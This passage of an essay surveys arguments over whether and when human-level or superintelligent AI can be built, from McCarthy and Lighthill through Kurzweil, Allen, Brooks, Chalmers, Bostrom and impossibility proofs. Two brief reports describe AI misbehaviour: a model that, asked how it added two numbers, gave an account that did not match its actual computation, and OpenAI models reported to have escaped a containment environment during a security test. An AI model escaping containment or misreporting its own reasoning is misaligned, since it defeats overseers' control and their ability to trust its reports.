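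John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, made a similar complaint in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* and added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal does call trying every possible answer inefficient, but that does not show that researchers had a way round the problem in 1973. They used the term "heuristic" for a device that reduces the explosion, such as a rule of thumb about which moves to consider. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about how far general-purpose heuristics would go.

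### McCarthy's position

McCarthy blamed the failed forecasts on inventors' misplaced confidence in general problem-solving schemes. Every now and then, he wrote, someone invents a scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. The General Problem Solver was one such scheme, and its inventors believed in it and published dates for their predictions. They might have met those dates if they had been right about the scheme. McCarthy expected one such scheme to prove adequate eventually, but wished inventors would express their hopes more cautiously.

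He would not give dates himself. When Lighthill complained about the standard of computer chess, McCarthy replied that master-level play probably awaited a way to put general patterns into programs, and that he didn't see how to set a date by which anyone must find it. (He did have £250 riding on better chess programs by 1978, and lost.)

In 2007 John McCarthy wrote that a few people thought human-level AI needed only more programs of the existing kind and larger stores of facts. Most researchers, he wrote, believed that it required new fundamental ideas, "and therefore it cannot be predicted" when anyone would achieve it. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. When a machine needed enormous computation to match a person, he took this as a sign that its designers didn't understand the task.

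McCarthy did not doubt that the goal was achievable. He described two lines of research, one that imitates people and one that studies the problems the world presents, and wrote that both should eventually succeed, adding, "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking." He also thought that an AI system might improve itself repeatedly by thinking about AI, though no existing system was good enough to begin.

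Both sides can therefore use McCarthy's premise that human-level AI needs new fundamental ideas. Those who think the subject is too distant to forecast can conclude that any date is guesswork and that nobody need plan around one, while those who think success cannot be ruled out can conclude that the ideas might come next year. The premise favours neither side because it leaves open how many ideas are missing and how quickly people will find them.

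His confidence that researchers would succeed "eventually" needs separate support, and it is hard to test because it sets no date. He was right in one small case, the game of Go. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and said that AI research would overcome it sooner or later. He thought the programs needed a way to divide a position into parts, as people do. Nine years later AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players using a different idea, neural networks that had learned to judge whole positions.

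### What the failures refuted

The deadline Simon set in 1965 passed in 1985. By the end of the century, the generation Minsky had allowed was also over, and Turing's and Good's forecasts had failed. These failures are a reason to distrust new dates that rest on similar grounds. Later statistical studies of old AI predictions tried to measure how far such dates can be trusted.

They also refuted the idea that general symbolic search on faster machines would be enough. Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one subject. MYCIN, an early example from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and, according to McCarthy, did better than practising doctors within its limits. But it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death, so its users had to supply the common sense. Companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, but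 many abandoned them by the end of the decade because they were costly to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases.

None of this showed that human-level AI was impossible. Lighthill came closest to claiming so when he suggested that ingenious software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself, since the brain relies on specialised hardware. McCarthy answered such arguments by saying that a computer can simulate any other machine, so the wrong hardware would make human-level AI slower but not impossible. It could still be too slow to be practical. But the combinatorial explosion does not make intelligence impossible. A human chess player faces the same 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines as the machine, examines hardly any of them, and often finds a good move.

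## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built? The dispute since 2006

Nobody can fully explain how the player finds that move. Since 2006 several writers have argued that engineers cannot build a machine with human intelligence until somebody can explain this. The view that superintelligence is too distant to forecast rests on that premise, which the success of neural networks has since severely tested.

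### Materials without a design

Alan Winfield has compared AI research to cathedral building since 2006. A builder with all the marble he could want still cannot build a cathedral without a design and the know-how to carry it out. Winfield used the comparison again in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast human-level machines by 2029. The marble stands for computing power, which Kurzweil expected to keep growing exponentially. Winfield thought engineers would also need new theories of intelligence, of how it develops, and of how it depends on a body. He added that even a robot with the right potential might need years to grow up, as a child does, and so not reach human level by 2029.

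In "A.I. Gone Awry", published in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006, the computer scientist Peter Kassan wrote, "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He thought neuroscience was almost going backwards, because in thirty years the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and cells that researchers had taken for mere scaffolding turned out to have other functions. His best evidence was the worm *C. elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons. Biologists had studied it for about forty years and mapped all its neural connections, yet nobody had produced a working computer model of its nervous system.

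Kassan also tried to measure how far artificial intelligence still had to go. He counted a thousand trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in the human cortex, each needing at least ten thousand numbers to describe it, while a connection in an artificial network needs only one. He concluded that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network. By 2025 companies were publishing networks with a trillion connections, which reduces Kassan's ratio to about ten million. Those networks could already write computer programs and answer questions on most subjects, so the ratio was a poor guide to what a network could do.

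### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the most influential version of the case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. By "singularity" they meant the point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human abilities. Kurzweil expected it around 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays it out, their argument has three steps:

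1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

They doubt the first route mainly because of the complexity brake, described in a passage that Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge to describe it and must keep enlarging their theories to fit what they find. The problem is especially bad in the brain, because evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. Someone who understands one transistor in a computer's memory understands the other billions, but neurons differ more the closer researchers look, so what they learn from one circuit may not carry over to the next.

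It helps to put numbers on this. The neurologist Steven Novella had suggested, purely as an illustration, that each one per cent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the last (Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, was discussing speech recognition as well as the brain). If each step is *g* times as hard as the one before, and research capacity doubles every *T* years, then each further step takes

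*T* × log₂ *g* years.

With *g* = 10 and capacity doubling every two years, each step takes about 6.6 years. Progress then continues at a constant pace even though capacity grows exponentially, so it does not accelerate as Kurzweil predicts. If *g* is only 2, each step takes two years. Nobody has measured *g* for brain science or counted the steps that remain. This is close to AI Impacts' complaint that knowing progress is slow and much work remains does not tell anyone whether researchers will finish by a given date.

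Not every science gets steadily harder, either. One of Kling's readers pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there.

Allen and Greaves denied that copying a brain would avoid the brake. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together. Within days, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Each is right about a different kind of understanding. Someone copying a brain does not need to know why it is intelligent, but does need to know what each part does when a signal reaches it, which a picture of the part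 may not show.

As for creating intelligence from scratch, Allen and Greaves thought existing programs were too brittle. Fookeer quotes their examples: a program that plays excellent chess cannot use its skill in other games, and the best medical programs cannot deduce that a tightrope walker has a great sense of balance. Within a dozen years, any chatbot could make that deduction. The chess example held up slightly better, since DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method in 2017, trained a separate network for each game.

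Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, and they made a forecast of their own. In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that truly significant conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". They meant this as an objection to Kurzweil's smooth acceleration, but it applies equally to their own date, because an unpredictable breakthrough can come early. Allen did not think the problem too remote to work on. By 2013 he had committed $500 million to his institute for brain science and had just launched another for AI, according to GeekWire.

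### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. If evolution had specified every circuit separately, he argued, the brain's design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design comes from the genome, which is far smaller. His estimate runs:

- 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits each = 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes
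- after compression, since the genome repeats itself a great deal: about 50 million bytes
- the share that concerns the brain, about half: 25 million bytes

Many commercial programs are bigger than Ray Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes. In the version of his argument that Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* attacks, he converted those bytes into a million lines of code.

The figure for the genome's size has varied. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put it at 23 million bytes and estimated that a record of the brain's connections alone would hold a million times as much information. He attributed the difference to processes, specified by the genome, that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organize themselves, partly in response to experience.

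His critics think this explanation undermines the estimate. The biologist PZ Myers compared the estimate to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must contain very little information. *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) argues that the genome is a seed, and that the process it starts keeps adding information. Novella objected to Kurzweil's idea of a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, arguing that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs sight to develop properly, and the language areas need speech. Kurzweil had also stressed that the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times. Novella replied that each copy has its own pattern of connections.

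Kurzweil has the stronger argument on one point. Fifty million bytes spread over 100 trillion synapses comes to about four millionths of a bit per synapse, so the genome cannot specify each connection. Growth, chance and experience must produce most of the variety that impressed Allen and Greaves, and a machine can have experience too. But the genome can be this short partly because it relies on chemistry, a living cell and a body, all of which a programmer would have to simulate or replace.

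A short program may also take a very long time to find. Turing's little number program was far smaller than 25 million bytes, yet he defied anyone to predict its next output. So the size of the genome can't be used to predict a date, and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on his assumption of exponential progress. Myers complained that Kurzweil never said how much science knows about the brain now or how much it needs to know, and without those two quantities an exponential curve has no starting point or endpoint.

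### An unknown gravity well

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, illustrates the difficulty of forecasting in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* by comparing AI research to flight. In his analogy, the field flew in balloons and gliders from 1956 until deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) gave it powered aircraft. He expects AI to change the world, as aircraft did. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, which no aircraft can reach however much engineers improve it. Getting there requires rockets, which nobody has invented.

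He then adds that nobody knows how deep the gravity well is. If two planets have the same density, the one with twice the diameter has twice the surface gravity, and rockets have to reach twice the speed to orbit it. The fuel they need rises much faster than that. For a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres a second, roughly the best that chemical fuels manage, the ratio of launch weight to final weight is e^(*v*/4.4), where *v* is the speed it must reach. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, this gives:

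| Diameter of the planet | Speed needed for a low orbit | Launch weight ÷ final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 miles (Earth) | 7.9 km/s | 6 |
| 16,000 miles | 15.8 km/s | 36 |
| 32,000 miles | 31.6 km/s | about 1,300 |

On the largest of these planets, a rocket would have to weigh 1,300 times as much as everything it put into orbit, including its engines and empty tanks. Brooks argues that two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. He thinks AI researchers are equally ignorant of the obstacles to their goal.

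That is a good argument for wide error bars, but it doesn't support Brooks's other claim, that the goal will stay out of reach "for a long, long time", since a well of unknown depth may be shallow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he said that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over a hundred years away. Kurzweil gave the same magazine a date of 2029. The economist Robin Hanson said it would take a century or so at most if people learn to copy brains, and two to four centuries if they don't. We would expect such a wide spread if nobody knows how deep the well is. Brooks admits, to his credit, that he held the belief before he looked for an analogy.

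His claim that present AI is an aircraft rather than a rocket needs evidence about present methods, which the later dispute over scaling supplies. A reader of his essay also pointed out that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there are many intermediate levels of ability between today's AI and a human mind. Partial successes along the way might show how hard human-level intelligence is to reach.

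### Building without a theory

Cathedrals are an awkward example for Winfield because medieval masons had no theory of structures. They worked from geometrical rules and from memories of which buildings had stood and which had fallen. Part of the choir vault at Beauvais fell in 1284, twelve years after its completion, but most of the great churches are still standing. Winfield allowed for this by asking for a design and "knowhow", which is much less than a scientific theory.

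The Wright brothers were in a similar position. In 1901 they tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel because the published figures for lift had misled them. The theory that let engineers calculate the lift of a whole wing came from Ludwig Prandtl in 1918, after aircraft had already been used in a world war. The Wrights understood a lot, including how to balance and steer an aircraft, but they learned much of it from measurement. Evolution is the extreme case, because it produced brains without any understanding of how they work.

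These builders had a way to produce variations and a test to tell good ones from bad. A builder who has both, and can make enough attempts, may not need a theory. Kassan and Allen wrote just before this method became the usual way to make an AI system.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the calculation gives good answers.

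The smallest possible example has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. Suppose that *w* starts at 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The network gives 6, so the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The next question is how the error would change if *w* rose slightly. Calculus gives the slope as 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising *w* lowers the error. The training program then moves *w* a small distance in that direction, say a hundredth of the slope:

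new *w* = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The output is now 6.54 and the squared error has fallen to about 6.05. After enough repetitions *w* settles at 3.

A language model learns in the same way, with billions of weights or more. The training program gives it a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right word. If *p* was 0.1, the error is 2.3, and if *p* was 0.5, it is 0.7. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network, and the program then adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

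Engineers choose the layout of the network, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights, and they understand all three. Training then sets the weights, and the finished network has no labels showing what each weight is for.

Kassan argued that no program could work out who "they" are in certain sentences without potentially unlimited knowledge of the world. In his example, a committee denies a group a parade permit either "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that by 2019 trained networks scored above 90 per cent on a test made of such pairs. Kassan was right that the task takes a great deal of knowledge, but nobody had to understand that knowledge well enough to write it down.

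Researchers in a field called interpretability have since tried to work out what such networks have learned. In 2024 a team at Anthropic picked out millions of patterns of activity inside one of the company's Claude models, many of which matched recognizable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A year later Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps by which a Claude model reaches an answer. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, patterns for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another found its last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

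Their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review, which had published both Allen and Kurzweil, put this kind of research on its yearly list of breakthrough technologies. But researchers still could not generally predict how a large model would behave by inspecting its weights. They had reached this partial understanding only after the models were in use, just as people built working wings before they understood them.

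### What the brain maps contain

Brain science has advanced a great deal since 2011, partly through Allen's institute. Researchers map a piece of tissue by cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing each with an electron microscope, and using software to trace every fibre from one slice to the next. People then correct the tracing. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, in which the Allen Institute played a leading part, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which includes recordings of about 75,000 of the neurons made while the animal watched videos.

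| Tissue | Cells | Synapses or connections |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 neurons | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | about 200,000, including other cell types | about 523 million |
| Human brain (estimated, not mapped) | about 100 billion neurons | about 100 trillion |

The human brain has about two million times as many synapses as the fly's and about 190,000 times as many as the mouse sample. The human estimates come from Stanford HAI's *Intertwined quest understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, which says science is at the "very beginnings" of explaining how intelligence arises from this wiring.

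A wiring map also falls far short of explaining how a brain works. Brooks points out that biologists had had the worm's full wiring diagram for about thirty years, and hundreds of people had worked on it, when the OpenWorm project to simulate the animal was by its own account less than half finished. This is good evidence for the complexity brake, but research on the fly gives some evidence against it. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole brain from its wiring map and the type of chemical signal each neuron sends, using the same simple equation for every neuron. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones set off feeding. Feeding is one simple behaviour, but simulating it did not require a separate theory of each cell.

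The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that computers can now simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified versions of mammal-sized brains. Nobody yet knows how much the simplified versions leave out. So far, Allen and Greaves look right on one narrow point, that science would not soon understand human cognition in detail.

### Reliability and generality

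Paul Allen and Mark Greaves were wrong to assume that progress in AI depends on how soon neuroscience explains the brain. They listed creating intelligence from scratch as a separate route, but assumed the "complexity brake", the tendency of progress to slow as a subject proves more complicated, would hold it back as well. Training has avoided much of that problem, because a network can learn a skill that nobody has analysed. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before neuroscience explains the brain, even if that explanation is a century away. Human-level AI might also be a century away, but the state of neuroscience is weak evidence either way.

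Part of the argument still holds as a claim about reliability. People who build by trial and error know that a thing has worked in the cases they tested, but without a theory they have little basis for predicting how it will perform in others, as the masons at Beauvais found. Kassan made this point in 2006, when he calculated that a grid of only 8 by 8 black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can test even a small network on every input. He also claimed that nobody can fix a network that misbehaves. That was too strong, because further training often changes the behaviour, but it does not guarantee how the network will behave in cases the engineers did not try.

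Modern systems have this weakness. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* describes a language model as an enormous fitted curve, and warns that for any question it seems to handle, some slight rewording may make it fail. OpenAI knew exactly how it had trained two of its models, but in July 2026 it disclosed that they had escaped the environment built to contain them during a security test, as the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) recounts.

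One could also restate Allen's argument as the claim that training without understanding yields a collection of skills, but never the general, flexible intelligence that a person brings to an unfamiliar problem. The experts at the University of Sydney make a related point, saying that AI cannot yet learn "on the run". This version of the argument is harder to settle because an AI's failures and successes are both difficult to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that people find obvious, so such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant score on one kind of test does not show that an AI has general intelligence.

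Understanding is most likely to become necessary again where nobody can score the answers. Training requires a signal that one answer is better than another. The rules of chess provide one, and in mathematics a program can check a formal proof line by line, so a machine can keep improving after it surpasses the best people. There is no such check for a country's forty-year pension plan. If a machine's designers cannot tell a superhuman plan from a merely persuasive one, they cannot train the machine to choose the superhuman plan.

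## Arguments that superintelligence is possible, and attempts to prove it is not

Superhuman plans are hard to judge, which may limit what engineers can achieve by training, but this does not show that superintelligence is impossible. Some philosophers and computer scientists cite the brain and the speed of electronics to argue that superintelligence can exist. Others claim to have proved that nobody will build even human-level AI. None of those proofs succeeds, but their failure does not show that superintelligence is possible.

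### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than anyone. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+.
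3. Soon after that, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. If he had counted anything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater, his conclusion would be that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, which is trivially true. But a lack of ability is not a defeater, so his argument is wrong if people cannot build AI.

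Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

One weakness of the argument from evolution is that human intelligence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Everyone who considers the argument lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Crows and octopuses give some independent evidence. Both are good at solving problems, although the last ancestor that octopuses shared with us had at most a very simple nervous system. Some of the ingredients of intelligence have therefore evolved more than once,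 but only humans have developed science, and that step may have taken a great deal of luck.

Chalmers's argument for getting from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He points out that human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. He expects AI made by machine learning to be easier to improve. So although brain simulation is a good reason to think human-level AI is possible, it is a poor reason to expect anything more intelligent. Chalmers replies that simulated brains on fast hardware could help people find a better method.

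The step to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, but logic alone cannot show whether it does.

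Chalmers was more cautious about dates than many who shared his conclusion. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Bostrom's case from hardware

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives physical reasons to expect that machines could go well beyond the human level. He compares the materials of a brain with those of a computer:

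| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | about 200 operations a second | about 2 billion operations a second |
| Speed of signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return in ten milliseconds | about 60 centimetres across | over 1,000 kilometres across |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | roughly a hundred times as much in a cheap smartphone |

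People can also copy a program. It takes around thirty years to raise and train each surgeon. Once one program had learned surgery, a hospital could have a thousand copies the same day, and the copies could share what each learned afterwards.

Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain that runs a million times faster than a biological one. It would get through a thousand years of thinking in

1,000 × 365 × 24 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 8.8 hours,

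or about one working day.

That speed does not follow directly from the table, because a brain's connections all work at once. Suppose each of its 100 trillion synapses passes one signal a second. A processor that handled these signals one at a time, at two billion a second, would need about 14 hours to do what the brain does in one second. To think faster than a person, a machine would need either a very large number of processors working in parallel or a program that needs fewer operations.

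The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to relying on speed alone, but it is weaker when the machine can already do what people do. Such a machine could soon be far ahead of every human mathematician, since mathematics needs little besides thought. Its advantage in medicine would be smaller, because it would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Bostrom's figures make superintelligence plausible in at least some fields once human-level AI exists, but they do not show that anyone can write the program.

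### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem in logic, published by Kurt Gödel in 1931, shows that no machine can equal the human mind. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a machine can follow to derive theorems. In a passage reprinted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), Lucas explains that any consistent system able to do simple arithmetic cannot prove some formulas "which we can see to be true".

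Call the system F. Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". The reasoning then goes:

1. Suppose that F proves G. F can then also confirm that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so F is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G.
3. That is exactly what G asserts, so G is true.

Lucas held that every computer corresponds to some system of this kind. He argued that a mathematician can see that the system's G is true, but the computer cannot prove it, so the mathematician's mind cannot be that computer or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and concluded that the brain must use physical processes no computer can simulate.

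The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To assert G itself, she must also know that F is consistent. She may be confident of this for a small textbook system, but she could hardly know it of a program complicated enough to match her own mind, especially since people often hold contradictory beliefs. In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to an earlier version of the argument. Turing had also replied, in 1950, that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines, since another machine may prove what the first could not.

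Penrose's conclusion also conflicts with a widely held view about physics, the physical Church–Turing thesis. As Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If the thesis is true and the brain is physical, a computer could in principle calculate whatever a brain does. Nobody can prove the thesis mathematically, so Penrose can deny it. But Chalmers points out that if brains use a quantum process no ordinary computer can reproduce, engineers might build machines that use it too. Human-level AI would then require a breakthrough in physics, but it would not be impossible.

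Some recent papers draw narrower conclusions from the same mathematics. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) states that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, it does not aim to separate AI systems from human reasoners. *The Relativity of AGI* claims that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every machine, whether it is an AGI, and that a machine therefore cannot use such certificates to guide its own improvement. If this is correct, it limits what people can prove about machines, not what machines can do. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but many programs do stop. Fox also argues that the best-known theorem used for such results does not in general apply to traits like intelligence.

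### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible even if the mind is entirely physical. They reason that a computer only runs mathematical models, so it can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate model of that system. They think nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system, by which they mean one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. The brain and the society it lives in are both complex systems in this sense.

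The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, someone who follows a single case for long enough finds the same average as someone who looks at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a gambler's wealth grows by half or falls by two-fifths, with equal probability:

- The average over many gamblers is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round.
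- The long-run rate for one gambler is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical gambler has about 50 pence. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average predicts a single gambler's result very poorly.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantees apply only when the situations in which a network is used follow the same statistical pattern as its training data. Human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so even an excellent score on past data doesn't guarantee that a network will perform well in the future.

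Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine has no guarantee that the future will resemble the past, but it can succeed without one. People also learn from the past without that guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world without first having a complete mathematical model of it. To show that computers cannot do the same, Landgrebe and Smith need a further premise that the mathematics of ergodicity does not provide.

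They also answer an objection based on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of its surroundings. Even then, they say, the simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events. Nobody can make those measurements, but engineers may not need them. The 2024 fruit-fly simulation predicted some of the fly's behaviour without modelling individual particles. Each person also lives only one course of events, so a simulation that behaved throughout one lifetime as an ordinary person might would be human-level AI.

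Landgrebe and Smith allow that a perfect simulation of a brain may be possible in principle. Their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI therefore rests on their belief that the human mind cannot create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of machine learning.

They also criticize the tests that others cite as evidence of machine intelligence. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a faulty test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

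### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They agree that a human-level machine is possible in principle, but claim to prove that nobody can make one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of situations paired with what people did in them. They give her very generous conditions:

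- Her data contain no errors, and she can draw more samples whenever she likes.
- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job exists and fits in her computer's memory.
- She does not have to succeed every time, and her program only has to choose humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance.

If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them in a given situation, a random guess is humanlike 1 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do a little better than that. In symbols, it must choose a humanlike behaviour with probability at least

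|B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(*n*),

where |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| the number that people might show in situation *s*. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n*, the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1. It knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, whatever the method.

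Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This would give her a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. No such way exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no fast learning method.

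If the work doubles with every added digit, a problem with 100 digits takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Hardness results of this kind also depend on the assumption that there is no fast method for a large family of related problems. Nearly all computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

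*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the learning method must work on any pattern that a computer can quickly generate. Dr. Ingenia only has to learn human behaviour, which is one highly structured pattern. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every quickly generated pattern, which leaves open whether one could learn human behaviour.

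Guerzhoy demonstrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels on photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn in practice to label those photographs, although neural networks were doing this well by 2012. It would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

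A learning method works in practice because it has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detected the same small features anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Children must also have suitable biases, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. Engineers do not know all of those biases and may never find equally good ones. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite claim, that machines can learn human-level intelligence.

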